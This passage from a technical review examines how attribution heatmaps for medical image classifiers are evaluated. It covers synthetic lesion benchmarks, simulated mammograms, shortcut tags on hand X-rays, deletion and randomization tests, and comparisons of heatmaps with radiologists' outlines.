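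The experiment examined pre-training, which means training a network on another task before the one of interest. It used VGG-16, a network design from 2014. One network was first trained to classify ordinary photographs from ImageNet, and another to distinguish women's brain scans from men's. The researchers then retrained each on the lesion task to five degrees, from only the first block of layers up to the whole network. They scored the heatmaps of common attribution methods by precision, using only the 2,371 test images that every network had classified correctly.

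All networks were more than 90% accurate except those with only the first block retrained. The networks pre-trained on photographs were the most accurate, but their heatmaps were often worse. With only one or two blocks retrained, pre-training on photographs gave lower precision for every attribution method. With deconvolution the difference was visible, as the important pixels formed a regular grid in roughly the shape of the brain. Among networks of similar accuracy, those pre-trained on brain scans had better heatmaps throughout. A developer who picks the most accurate network might therefore get less precise heatmaps.

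Precision alone can't distinguish between two possible causes of a low score. The attribution methods may describe a network badly when it still contains detectors for cats and cars, or the network may really be responding to brain tissue outside the lesions. The second cause is plausible because the lesions are multiplied into the image and the tissue shows through them, so nearby pixels can act as suppressors. Oliveira and colleagues expect such suppressors to arise but did not measure how much the networks used them.

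The more worrying result for a clinic is that precision ranged from very good to very poor between individual images, even though the network had classified all of them correctly. A good average on a benchmark like this one is therefore weak evidence that the heatmap for a particular patient is accurate.

### LLIFT

Lesions made from blurred noise don't look much like disease. Wilming, Ozseker and colleagues (2026), in *Local Label-Informed Feature Transfer for Generating Ground-Truth Medical Images*, propose to learn the lesion's appearance from data instead. Their framework, LLIFT, takes a healthy slice $x$ and a mask $m$ that is 1 inside a chosen box and 0 elsewhere. A generative network produces new content $g$, and the finished image is

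$$\hat{x} = (1-m)\odot x + m \odot g$$

where $\odot$ means multiplying pixel by pixel. Outside the box the result is identical to the healthy slice. This holds whatever the network does, so any difference between the two images must lie inside the box.

The first variant is a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which two networks train against each other. A generator fills the box, and a discriminator learns to distinguish the result from slices in the "pathological" class. Neither network receives the locations of the lesions in the training slices. The final discriminator takes the whole image and a copy with the box blanked out, because earlier versions missed small lesions when given only the whole image and lacked the surrounding anatomy when given only the box.

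The discriminator can recognise many generated slices from that second view, the blanked copy, however realistic the lesion is. In a training slice, the lesions usually lie outside the randomly placed box and remain visible after blanking, but in a generated slice the only lesion is inside the box and disappears. The generator can compensate only by making its lesion more convincing in the full view, which may lead it to produce lesions more conspicuous than those it is meant to imitate.

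The second variant starts from Stable Diffusion, a large model that generates pictures by removing noise step by step. The researchers retrained it on pathological slices with ControlNet, an add-on that uses an image with an empty box to guide the result. They took the boxes from other slices so that the model would learn what lesions look like but not where they occur. Because the model redraws the whole slice, slightly altering pixels everywhere, a final step restores the healthy pixels around the box.

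To judge realism, Wilming and colleagues used the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). A network trained on photographs converts each image into a list of features, and the FID compares two sets of images by the averages $\mu$ and covariances $\Sigma$ of those features:

$$\mathrm{FID} = \|\mu_1-\mu_2\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\big)$$

A lower value means that the sets are more alike. The two variants work at different image sizes, so the columns can't be compared with each other:

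| Sets compared | GAN | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy and healthy | 27.87 | not given |
| Healthy and pathological | 41.75 | 5.84 |
| Generated and pathological | 41.69 | 7.61 |
| Generated and healthy | not given | 4.78 |

The GAN's images are about as far from the pathological slices (41.69) as untouched healthy slices are (41.75), so by this measure adding the lesion brought them almost no closer. The diffusion images are further from the pathological slices than the healthy ones are. The abstract nevertheless presents it as a success that the generated images reach a distance comparable to the one between healthy and pathological slices.

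Wilming and colleagues acknowledge this reading and reply that the unchanged background dominates the FID when only a small box differs. That is a fair criticism of the measure, but it makes the numbers uninformative rather than favourable. It also isn't the whole story. The pathological slices differ from healthy ones only by a few small lesions too, and the FID does appear to register those, since it rises from 27.87 to 41.75. (They contain three to five lesions each, which may be more than a generated slice does.)

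A bigger problem is that the pathological slices are the artificial images of Oliveira and colleagues, so LLIFT has learned to imitate blurred noise. With this training data, it can at best reproduce the lesions it was meant to improve on. Wilming and his co-workers call training on real disease the natural next step, and say that by "realistic" they mean real anatomy and a plausible task, not clinical realism. No radiologists rated the images, and some of the diffusion model's lesions look like missing tissue or other structures that aren't lesions.

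Wilming and colleagues also did not score any attribution method on the images. Anyone who does will have to decide which pixels inside the box count as correct. If a lesion fills a fifth of the box, a heatmap that marks exactly the lesion has a precision of only 0.2 against the whole box. Counting only the pixels that changed doesn't help much, because both generators redraw everything in the box. If the generator leaves a faint seam at the border, a classifier may also learn to detect the seam, which is inside the box but unrelated to a lesion.

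### Mammograms simulated from the anatomy up

A simulation can avoid pasting by modelling the patient first and then simulating the image. *Knowledge-based in silico models and dataset for the comparative evaluation of mammography* (Sizikova, Saharkhiz and colleagues, 2023) describes a dataset made this way at the US Food and Drug Administration. The dataset, M-SYNTH, contains about 45,000 images of 1,200 digital breasts, 300 at each of four levels of breast density (the proportion of gland tissue to fat).

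A program generates each breast with randomly varied anatomy, and engineering software then squeezes it to a thickness of 3.5 to 6 cm, as a mammography machine would. Half the breasts receive one mass with a spiky outline, placed at the end of a milk duct. The mass has a radius of 5, 7 or 9 mm and is 1.0, 1.06 or 1.1 times as dense as gland tissue.

The last step simulates the X-ray exposure. Software follows individual photons from the source through the breast to a detector modelled on a commercial Siemens machine, using random numbers to determine where each photon scatters or is absorbed. The researchers repeated this at five doses, from 20% to 100% of the recommended dose, which would be unethical with a real patient. At 20%, a fifth as many photons arrive, so the relative noise in each pixel is about $\sqrt{5} \approx 2.2$ times as high.

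A simplified calculation shows how faint a mass can be. If a thickness $d$ of gland tissue lets through a share $e^{-\mu d}$ of the photons, then a mass with $\rho$ times the density of the gland tissue it replaces changes the number that arrive by the factor

$$e^{-(\rho-1)\mu d}$$

With $\mu = 0.8$ per cm, a typical value for these X-rays, and a mass 1 cm thick, the densest kind of mass removes about 8% of the photons and the middle kind about 5%. A mass of density 1.0 removes none, so it is visible only where it has displaced fat. In a very dense breast, the program records the mass's exact location, but the pixels there may contain almost no information about it. A heatmap that left them blank could hardly be called wrong. Scattered photons also carry a little of the mass's shadow beyond its outline, so pixels outside it may contain some information about the mass.

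Simulated masses have an advantage over the brain lesions because researchers can deliberately make them hard to see. A researcher could apply an attribution method to images of the same digital breast with masses of decreasing density, and test whether the heatmap fades before the classifier starts to miss them.

It is uncertain whether simulated breasts resemble real ones closely enough, but there is some evidence that they do. Sizikova and colleagues trained a classifier on 410 real mammograms and tested it on M-SYNTH. It did worse than classifiers trained on the simulated images, but like them it detected larger and denser masses more easily. Each test set had only 50 images. The effect of dose is less clear, because the abstract reports that accuracy falls as the dose goes down, while the results section reports minimal impact.

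*T-SYNTH* (Wiedeman, Sarmakeeva and colleagues, 2025), the successor to M-SYNTH, improves on its ground truth by adding masks that label the tissues and the lesion pixel by pixel. It also grows each lesion with a model of tumour biology, in which the lesion spreads more easily through soft tissue than through stiff tissue. Detectors trained on both real patients' images and simulated ones found more lesions in other patients than detectors trained on real images alone, though the results varied a lot between runs.

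Images from a diffusion model retrained on just 16 real lesions worked even better as extra training data than T-SYNTH. Wiedeman and colleagues had expected this, because nobody had matched the simulated breasts to that hospital's patients. They also report a visible difference between simulated and real images, much of it due to the secret software that manufacturers use to process raw images. T-SYNTH has no calcifications, the tiny mineral deposits that are another common sign of breast cancer.

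Neither collection came with a test of attribution methods, but Lago and colleagues have since scored heatmaps on M-SYNTH.

### A hospital tag on hand X-rays

*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tests whether a heatmap exposes a shortcut the classifier has learned, whereas inserted lesions test whether it finds the disease. The researchers worked mainly with X-rays of children's hands, which radiologists use to estimate bone maturity, and trained networks to sort the images into five age groups. Before training, they added one of three spurious signals to all images in the pre-puberty group: an "MGH" tag, a pattern of stripes, or a slight blur of the background.

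This design answers the objection that nobody knows whether a network uses the pixels it was meant to use. For each network, the researchers took images that it did not assign to the target group $j$, added the signal, and counted how many moved there:

$$P\big(\mathrm{class}(f(x_{\text{tagged}})) = j \;\big|\; \mathrm{class}(f(x)) \neq j\big)$$

A network counted as relying on the signal if its score was above 0.85, and as normal if its score was below 0.1 for every signal and every group. The score therefore measures each network's dependence on the signal, which none of the lesion benchmarks above can do.

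They then compared heatmaps using structural similarity, reading 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image, and guided backpropagation passes only positive signals back through the network. For the hospital tag on hand X-rays, the averages were:

| Comparison | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
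| Network that relies on the tag, tagged image, against a map of the tag alone | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Normal network, tagged image, against a map of the tag alone | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| The two networks against each other, images without a tag | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

Heatmaps mark the tag when the network depends on it (first row), but they mark it nearly as much when the network doesn't (second row). Guided backpropagation does best in the first row but has the most false alarms in the second.

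The blurred background was much harder to find. For networks that relied on it, similarity to the correct map fell to between 0.13 and 0.21. An appendix table gives 0.49 to 0.92 for what appears to be the same comparison, so the size of the drop is uncertain. A blur also has no noticeable outline, and an auditor who saw it highlighted might conclude only that the network was looking at the background.

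The third row represents an auditor who doesn't know about the tag and has only untagged images. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that heatmaps give such a person no warning. Their numbers support this less clearly than the first two rows support the finding about false alarms. For three of the four methods, the similarity between the two networks' heatmaps was 0.35 to 0.39, which is weak on their own scale, so the heatmaps did look different. The numbers don't include the similarity between two normal networks trained separately. If that were also about 0.37, the difference would be ordinary variation, but if it were 0.8, an auditor could learn to recognise the difference as a warning sign.

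*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) uses information theory to measure how much an explanation reveals about whether the network relies on a spurious signal. It found that explanations contain a significant amount of this information even when the signal isn't known in advance. This is compatible with the finding that people miss it, since a statistical test can detect a pattern that no one would notice by eye.

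Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a classifier for use, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The classifier sorted dog breeds, not X-rays. These were the median answers for networks that relied on a spurious signal:

| Explanation shown | Not told about possible signals | Told about them |
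|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 3 | 3 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores (TCAV) | 3 | 2 |

TCAV measures how strongly a class depends on a concept that the user defines with example images, such as "has a tag". Only people who saw TCAV scores and knew what to look for rejected the bad classifier. The researchers conclude that the other explanations were ineffective. That seems slightly too harsh, because people who saw SmoothGrad heatmaps without a warning rated normal networks 4 and bad ones 3, though they rejected neither.

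TCAV can't find a shortcut that nobody has thought of, because someone has to supply examples of it. The team therefore tried ACE, a program that cuts images into segments and proposes concepts by itself. ACE isolated the tag in only 25% of the images and was ineffective for the stripes and the blur.

Later work suggests that the false alarms are the more serious problem. In 2019, Lapuschkin and co-workers used relevance propagation on a network that told horses from cars, and the heatmaps highlighted a photographer's watermark that was more common in one class. In the watermark study described earlier, Clark and colleagues used relevance propagation with the same settings, and the watermark stood out even for networks that had never seen one in training. The 2019 heatmaps may well have highlighted a real shortcut, but they would probably have looked much the same without one.

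An engineer who already suspects that a classifier relies on a tag in the X-rays can test this without a heatmap, by pasting the tag onto untagged X-rays and counting how many diagnoses change. Heatmaps would be more useful if they led the engineer to suspect the tag, but the evidence that they do is weak.

### Realism, exactness and transfer

| Images | What is real | What is known | Evidence about real patients |
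|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial brain lesions | the healthy brain | the outline of every lesion | none |
| LLIFT | the healthy brain | the box that contains every change | none |
| M-SYNTH and T-SYNTH | nothing, but the physics is detailed | the position, size and density of the mass | some agreement with classifiers trained on real mammograms |
| Tagged hand X-rays | everything but the tag | the position of the tag and whether the network depends on it | real X-rays carry similar tags |

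There is a trade-off here between realism and exact ground truth. The blurred-noise lesions are the least realistic but have the most exact ground truth. LLIFT has less exact ground truth and aims for realism, but hasn't yet achieved it. The tagged X-rays avoid the trade-off because a person also adds the tag to a real hospital image, so pasting one on reproduces the real process. This only helps with shortcuts like tags. A network that recognises a scanner from the general look of its images is closer to the blur case, where heatmaps did worst.

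A heatmap may also highlight bright lesions only because of their contrast, as it did with the watermark, so Oliveira and colleagues were right to score edge filters alongside the attribution methods.

Real disease also changes more than a single area of tissue. A brain tumour pushes healthy tissue aside and makes it swell, and dementia shrinks the whole brain. In the brain benchmarks, every pixel outside the inserted lesion or box is unchanged. A heatmap that marked the surrounding tissue would therefore be a false positive on those images, but it might be correct in a patient.

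## Tests that delete pixels or scramble the classifier

Nobody knows in advance which pixels of a real patient's X-ray are informative, so researchers often evaluate heatmaps with tests that need no ground truth. One is the deletion test, which removes pixels from the image and measures how the classifier's output changes. Researchers can also scramble the classifier itself and check how the heatmap changes, which is called a randomization test.

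### A deletion curve

Pixel flipping, the basic deletion test, removes pixels in order of importance and reruns the classifier after each step. If the heatmap is faithful, the classifier's output should fall quickly.

Suppose an X-ray has four patches, and the classifier's score is

$$s = 3a + b - 2$$

where $a$ is 1 while patch A is visible and 0 once it is gone, and $b$ does the same for patch B. Patches C and D have no effect. The complete image has a score of 2 and a probability of 0.88. These are the probabilities as patches disappear:

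| Order of deletion | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 0.88 | 0.27 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.25 |
| D, C, B, A | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.12 | 0.75 |
| Average over all orders | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.12 | 0.50 |

The last column is the area under the curve when straight lines join the points. For the first row it is $0.25 \times (0.88/2 + 0.27 + 0.12 + 0.12 + 0.12/2) = 0.25$. A lower area is better, and no order gives this classifier less than 0.25. The minimum differs between classifiers, so an area is hard to interpret without the area for a random order. An insertion test starts with an emptied image and restores the most important patches first, and a higher area is better.

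The ROAD score (short for Remove and Debias) uses both ends of the ranking. As Domeniconi and colleagues describe it, one removes a share $k$ of the pixels, once from the bottom of the ranking and once from the top, and averages the difference in probability over several shares:

$$\mathrm{ROAD} = \frac{1}{|K|}\sum_{k \in K}\big[f(x_{\text{without bottom } k}) - f(x_{\text{without top } k})\big]$$

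For the ranking A, B, C, D and shares of 25%, 50% and 75%, the differences are 0.61, 0.76 and 0.61, so the score is 0.66. A random ranking scores zero on average.

### What to put in the hole

Every deletion test has to replace the deleted pixel with another value, because an image can't have a missing pixel. The two-pixel classifier from the first section, $2x_1 - x_2$, gives the image $(0.8, 0.4)$ a score of 1.2. Turning pixel 2 black raises the score to 1.6, which agrees with the attribution of −0.4 that integrated gradients gives that pixel with a black baseline. Turning it mid-grey lowers the score to 1.1, which agrees with the attribution of +0.1 from a mid-grey baseline. A deletion test can therefore favour whichever method uses the test's replacement value as its baseline.

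In a medical image, the filler that replaces deleted pixels can also look like disease. Geiger, Wagner and colleagues (2025) point out in *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* that a collapsed lung can show up as a missing lung boundary. In manometry, which records pressure along the oesophagus, low values can mean that the normal muscle contractions are absent, so a patch of zeros can look like illness.

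Geiger and colleagues ran deletion tests on manometry recordings, chest X-rays and brain MRI with three fillers: the image's mean, the midpoint between its lowest and highest values, and the average healthy training image. The results varied with the filler, and the researchers found no clear criterion for choosing one. They also made a reference heatmap by taking integrated gradients with a zero baseline and blanking everything outside the annotated disease. They expected its deletion curves to be among the lowest, but they weren't consistently.

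They conclude that deletion tests don't measure whether an attribution is medically meaningful. But they concede that the classifier may use information outside the annotations, in which case the test correctly gave the reference heatmap a lower score. The reference heatmap is also at a disadvantage because every pixel outside the annotations has a value of zero, so once the annotated pixels are deleted, the rest are deleted in an arbitrary order.

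The paper proposes a better baseline for integrated gradients. The baseline should be a plausible image that closely resembles the patient's and gets a neutral output from the classifier, in effect a healthy version of the same patient. Two kinds of generative network produce these images. Replacing a zero baseline with the best of the new ones cut the share of attribution outside the annotated region from 85% to 72% on manometry recordings, from 65% to 60% on brain scans, and from 92% to 85% on chest X-rays, although simply blurring the X-ray already gave 87%.

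These figures measure agreement with annotations rather than faithfulness, and the two can conflict here. If the generator removes an opacity but leaves a scanner marker, the marker is identical in the image and the baseline, so it gets no attribution however much the classifier relies on it. Checking whether the classifier's output on the baseline is neutral would expose this, provided the marker alone keeps the score up.

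### Missingness bias

Masking parts of an image can also push a classifier towards a particular answer. In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) show a brain scan that a vision transformer correctly classifies as "tumor". When they black out patches away from the tumour, the answer changes to "healthy", although the tumour is still visible. The drift towards "healthy" persisted when they avoided masking the central patches, where tumours are most likely to be.

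A deletion test on this classifier would give a heatmap a better score for highlighting irrelevant tissue, because blacking out that tissue lowers the tumour probability. For a healthy patient, the output would probably stay at "healthy" whatever the order of deletion, so the test couldn't distinguish a good heatmap from a bad one. LIME and Shapley values have the same problem before any test is run, because they compute their scores from masked copies of the image.

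Sridhar and colleagues measure the bias by comparing how often each class $c$ comes up among masked images ($q_c$) and clean ones ($p_c$):

$$\text{bias} = \sum_c q_c \ln\frac{q_c}{p_c}$$

If a classifier answers "tumor" for 50% of the clean scans but 10% of the masked ones, the bias is $0.1\ln 0.2 + 0.9\ln 1.8 \approx 0.37$. The measure compares only overall frequencies, so a classifier that guessed at random on the masked scans, with the same frequencies as on the clean ones, would have a bias of zero.

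### Retraining, blending and correcting the output

ROAR (Remove and Retrain) is meant to test whether accuracy falls because the deleted pixels held useful information or only because the network wasn't trained on images with holes. The tester deletes the top-ranked pixels from all the images, trains a new network on the altered images, and measures its accuracy. Since the new network has been trained on images with holes, the missing pixels probably mattered if its accuracy is still low.

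ROAR tests a newly trained network instead of the one the heatmap explains. Suppose a pneumonia classifier relies only on a scanner marker, and a faithful heatmap highlights the marker. After the marker is deleted, the new network can learn to use the lung opacity instead, and accuracy may hardly fall. ROAR would then give the faithful heatmap a bad score. If a heatmap highlights the opacity in every sick patient, the new network can also learn that a hole over the lung means pneumonia. Testing eight attribution methods at four deletion levels takes 32 rounds of training.

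ROAD avoids retraining by replacing the deleted pixels with a noisy blend of their surroundings, which makes the deletion harder to detect. This should work well for scattered pixels, but if a heatmap marks only the middle of a pale opacity, the blend comes from the opacity's rim and restores what was deleted.

Sridhar and colleagues correct the classifier's output without changing the network or the black patches. Their method, MCal, replaces $z$, the list of class scores for a masked image, with $Wz + b$. It chooses the constants $W$ and $b$ so that masked copies get the same class as the clean image. This reduced the bias on brain MRI, chest X-rays and microscope images of breast tissue, though retraining the whole network worked better on the brain scans. On brain MRI, LIME and Shapley explanations of the corrected classifier were also better at identifying patches that preserve its answer.

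A correction this simple can't restore information that masking has removed. In some of the masked training images, the mask covers the tumour, but MCal is still trained to answer "tumor", so it may partly be learning to guess. The resulting heatmap also describes the corrected classifier, which the hospital would have to use in place of the original.

### Deletion tests reward marking a suppressor

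Even with a perfect filler, a deletion test can count a region as important when that region has no association with the disease. Haufe and colleagues consider this second problem fundamental. The classifier that subtracts shoulder brightness from lung brightness is right 97% of the time. Setting the shoulder to its average brightness lowers this to 87%, so a deletion test counts the shoulder as important, although it has no association with pneumonia.

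Adding a corner patch that the classifier ignores shows how this affects the scores. One heatmap marks only the lung, and another marks the lung strongly and the shoulder weakly. When the tester deletes the lowest-ranked patch first, the second heatmap leads to the corner being deleted, and accuracy stays at 97%. In the first heatmap the shoulder and the corner are tied, so the shoulder is deleted first half the time, and accuracy averages 92%. The second heatmap therefore scores higher, even though it violates the statistical association property (SAP). Retraining the classifier doesn't change this, because the best possible classifier without the shoulder is also right only 87% of the time.

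People who want explanations to be true to the model won't see this as a fault, but a good deletion score still isn't evidence that the highlighted region is related to the disease.

Tracking one patient's output instead of accuracy can give the opposite result. For the patient with $x = (2, 1)$, setting the shoulder to its average raises the pneumonia score from 0.69 to 1.41. A test that gives higher marks for early falls in the output would therefore mark a heatmap down for ranking the shoulder near the top.

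### Scrambling the weights

Julius Adebayo, who later led the study of hospital tags on hand X-rays, proposed the parameter randomization test with several co-workers in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). It has three steps:

1. Compute a heatmap for the trained network.
2. Replace the network's weights with random numbers, either everywhere, layer by layer from the output down (called cascading), or in one layer only.
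3. Compute the heatmap again and compare the two.

If a heatmap stays the same when the network's weights are randomized, it must come mostly from the image, because a network with random weights has learned nothing about pneumonia. The blob in the middle of every X-ray fails this test, even though it was stable under small changes. The gradient of a linear classifier passes, because it consists of the weights. A companion test compares the network with one trained on shuffled labels. According to the 2024 review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, the 2018 experiments showed that guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, which combines it with Grad-CAM, didn't depend on what the network had learned.

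Some researchers went on to recommend discarding methods that fail the test. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) argue against this in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. Binder co-invented relevance propagation, which does badly on it, but the objections can be checked independently.

One objection concerns noise. The test often measures similarity with the structural similarity index, which for two heatmap patches with the same mean is roughly

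$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB}}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is their covariance and $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances. Two heatmaps from a random number generator have a covariance near zero, so they get an almost perfect score without explaining anything. The gradients of ReLU networks behave partly like noise, which gives gradient methods an advantage over smoother ones.

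Another objection is that a faithful heatmap shouldn't change completely when only the upper layers are randomized. Suppose the lower layers add pixels 1 and 2 and ignore pixels 3 and 4, and the upper layers multiply the sum by a weight $w$. The gradient is $(w, w, 0, 0)$. If randomization changes $w$ from 2 to −0.7, pixels 3 and 4 correctly stay at zero. Apart from overall scale, the two heatmaps are then exact opposites, or identical if the comparison ignores signs. Binder and colleagues cite work in which integrated gradients failed the test when signs were ignored and passed when they were kept.

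Many networks also have skip connections, which carry a signal past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomized a single layer of such a network, its class scores stayed strongly correlated with the original ones, so a faithful heatmap should stay similar too.

The test result also depends on the choice of images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) put two objects in each image and trained one network to recognise the first and another to recognise the second. Both the plain gradient and guided backpropagation highlighted the object that determined the label and produced different heatmaps for a random network, so both passed. In an ordinary photograph with one prominent object, the heatmaps for a trained and a random network may both highlight that object because there is little else to highlight.

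Passing the scrambling test shows only that a heatmap depends on the classifier's weights, and noise can also pass. Failing is stronger evidence against a method if the whole network was randomized than if the lower layers were left intact or the output hardly changed.

### Eight methods on chest X-rays

Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, brought the randomization test to radiology along with three other criteria. The details here come from the 2020 preprint, *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*. The researchers trained networks on 8,646 X-rays for pneumothorax and 12,039 for pneumonia, and asked of each method:

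- Does it locate the disease better than the average of all the annotated regions in the training and validation data?
- Does the heatmap change when the whole network is random? To pass, the similarity between the two heatmaps had to fall below the average for two different X-rays.
- Does it stay similar when one trains the same kind of network again? The threshold was a structural similarity of 0.5.
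- Does it stay similar in a network of a different design, with the same threshold?

In this table, the first answer in each cell is for pneumothorax and the second for pneumonia. XRAI builds on integrated gradients but scores whole regions.

| Method | Locates disease | Changes with random weights | Similar after retraining | Similar in another design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | no / no | no / yes | no / no | no / no |
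| SmoothGrad | no / no | no / yes | no / no | no / no |
| Integrated gradients | no / no | no / no | no / no | no / no |
| Smoothed integrated gradients | no / no | no / yes | no / no | no / no |
| Grad-CAM | no / no | yes / yes | no / yes | no / yes |
| Guided backpropagation | no / no | yes / yes | no / yes | no / no |
| Guided Grad-CAM | no / no | yes / yes | yes / yes | no / yes |
| XRAI | yes / yes | no / no | yes / yes | no / yes |

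No method passed every test. Only XRAI located the disease better than the average mask, which is the same image for every patient, and XRAI failed the randomization test on both diseases. Arun and colleagues measured how well each method located the disease by the area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect. For pneumothorax, XRAI scored 0.224, the average mask 0.142, and a U-Net, a network trained to outline the disease, 0.404. The comparison slightly favors the U-Net, since it learned from outlines and the classifiers learned only from labels, but it supports the advice to use an outlining network if one wants outlines.

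As Arun and colleagues acknowledge, the location test also marks a heatmap down for correctly highlighting a chest tube outside the annotated region.

Their randomization results are less vulnerable than most to the objections of Binder and colleagues, because the pass mark applied only after every layer was random. Pure noise would also produce dissimilar heatmaps for different patients, so its score would be near the threshold, not far below it. The results also confirm that the outcome depends on the task. Guided backpropagation, the best-known failure of 2018, passed on both diseases, while the plain gradient passed on only one. A pass therefore applies to a particular combination of method, network and images.

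### Eyes, cattle and brain tumours

Later studies have repeated the randomization test on other kinds of image, with mixed results. *In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions* applied it to classifiers that detect glaucoma in photographs of the retina. Every method passed, with correlations of at most about 0.25 between the original and randomized heatmaps. The study compared seven sector totals per image instead of individual pixels, so it tested for changes in the heatmap's rough distribution, not its fine detail.

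*Classification of Foot-and-Mouth and Lumpy Skin Disease in Cattle* found a clearer failure. Randomizing the last block of the network changed the predicted class for between a third and two thirds of the images, yet heatmaps from a method called LeGrad kept a correlation above 0.93 with the originals. LeGrad's heatmaps did change once the rest of the network was randomized too. Heatmaps that multiply gradients by activations passed the test. The study calls passing "a weak guarantee" and used those heatmaps only as a record of what each network responds to, since no veterinary specialist had assessed them.

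*CSFINet-Based Multimodal MRI Image Segmentation and Survival Prediction* reports areas under the deletion and insertion curves, a randomization test and the share of attribution inside the lesion for all 47 brain tumour patients in its test set. Attribution tended to be more concentrated in the lesion when the network outlined the lesion more accurately (rank correlation 0.405). The paper presents its results as evidence of internal consistency, not of clinical meaning, which seems about right for these tests.

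### Different tests, different winners

If these tests all measured faithfulness, they should roughly agree on which methods are best. Binder and colleagues compared the randomization test with a deletion test that replaces patches with blurred copies. Guided backpropagation and relevance propagation did worse than the gradient and integrated gradients on the randomization test but clearly better on the deletion test. The noise objection explains part of this disagreement. But the deletion test has the usual problem with its filler, so it can't show which ranking is right.

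Haufe and colleagues cite further work in which faithfulness measures ranked the same methods inconsistently. They also cite a warning that a developer could choose the measure that makes a new method look most faithful. The developer could also choose the filler and deletion order that favor the method.

Some measures give good scores to obviously useless heatmaps. *Average drop* multiplies the image by the heatmap and records how far the class probability falls, with a small fall counting as good. Domeniconi and colleagues tried a heatmap with the value 0.5 everywhere except for one pixel at 0 and another at 1. Multiplying by this heatmap only dims the image, and the classifiers could still recognise it well enough for the heatmap to score about as well as real ones. The heatmap also scored well on ADCC, which combines average drop with two other measures, but it scored poorly on ROAD,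 because a ranking in which nearly all pixels are tied is close to random.

They then checked the measures against two artificial image sets with known answers, using ten attribution methods. Average drop had the lowest correlation with the true quality of the heatmaps. Their own measure, ARCC, combines ROAD with the other two parts of ADCC. It had the highest correlation on the geometric shapes they pasted onto *Where's Waldo?* scenes, and was about equal to ROAD on FunnyBirds, a set of artificial birds made by other researchers. For the shapes, they measured true quality by cosine similarity, which depends on the size of the scores as well as their order. ROAD uses only the order, so part of ARCC's lead may come from that choice.

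## Comparing heatmaps with clinicians' markings and decisions

Deletion and randomization tests don't need clinicians, but many medical papers use clinicians to evaluate heatmaps. Some researchers ask an expert to mark the disease and compare the markings with the heatmap, which measures plausibility. Others ask clinicians to diagnose patients with and without the heatmap and count the correct diagnoses, which measures usefulness. Neither method directly measures what the classifier computes.

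### Heatmaps against radiologists' outlines

The best-known comparison with experts appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in October 2022. Pranav Rajpurkar, the first author of the CheXNet paper, led it with Matthew Lungren and Adriel Saporta. Harvard Medical School's *Research suggests that compared with human clinicians, image heat maps underperform* describes how the team compared heatmaps from seven widely used attribution methods with human experts at locating ten conditions common on chest X-rays, such as lung lesions, fluid around the lungs and an enlarged heart. According to Ridley's *Solving the 'black box'*, all seven methods consistently did worse than the radiologists. The researchers concluded that heatmaps weren't yet reliable enough to validate individual clinical decisions.

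The human benchmark matters because two radiologists rarely draw the same outline. An overlap of 0.5 between a heatmap and one radiologist's outline would be poor if a second radiologist reached 0.9, but about as good as one could expect if the second also reached 0.5.

The result is a good reason not to use these heatmaps as outlines of disease, and Arun and colleagues reached the same conclusion. It is weaker evidence that the heatmaps misrepresented the classifier, because the classifier may need only part of the outlined area, as with the artificial brain lesions. For example, most of the evidence for an enlarged heart is at the edges of the heart and the ribcage, but someone asked to mark the heart would outline all of it.

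Some newer papers report much closer agreement. *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* compares Grad-CAM heatmaps with radiologists' outlines on 912 CT images and reports a mean intersection over union of 0.72. If the heatmap and the outline were the same size, about 84% of the heatmap would lie on the lesion. The heatmap's highest-scoring point fell inside the outline in 91% of the images, leaving about 80 in which it fell outside. Yet the paper counts only three to five cases in which the heatmap missed a lesion or didn't highlight it enough. In most of the roughly 80 images, the heatmap presumably highlighted the lesion but highlighted something else more strongly.

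*PulmoX-Net*, a 2026 study of a chest X-ray classifier, used clinicians' ratings instead of outlines. The clinicians reviewed 100 Grad-CAM heatmaps and found that 95 matched the expected region completely or partly. They also found that 9 of the 100 visibly highlighted an artefact. At least four heatmaps must therefore be in both groups, so a rating of "partial match" doesn't rule out a shortcut. One of the network's nine classes is "normal", and it's unclear what abnormal region clinicians could expect for that class.

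The reviewers saw heatmaps only for images that the network had classified correctly. This kind of review can't show whether the heatmaps would warn a clinician when the classifier is wrong, which is when the clinician would most need a warning.

### Two dermatologists and a hundred melanomas

A skin cancer study shows how much an agreement rate depends on how it is calculated. *Explainability agreement between dermatologists and five visual explanations techniques* (Giavina-Bianchi, Vitor et al., 2023) used 100 images that a network had correctly classified as melanoma. Two dermatologists, both authors of the paper, graded every lesion from 0 to 2 for asymmetry and irregular borders. They then graded the heatmaps on similar scales, without knowing which method had produced each one. Equal grades counted as total agreement, and grades one step apart as partial agreement. For colour, the dermatologists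 directly judged how well the hot areas of the heatmap matched the abnormal colours of the lesion.

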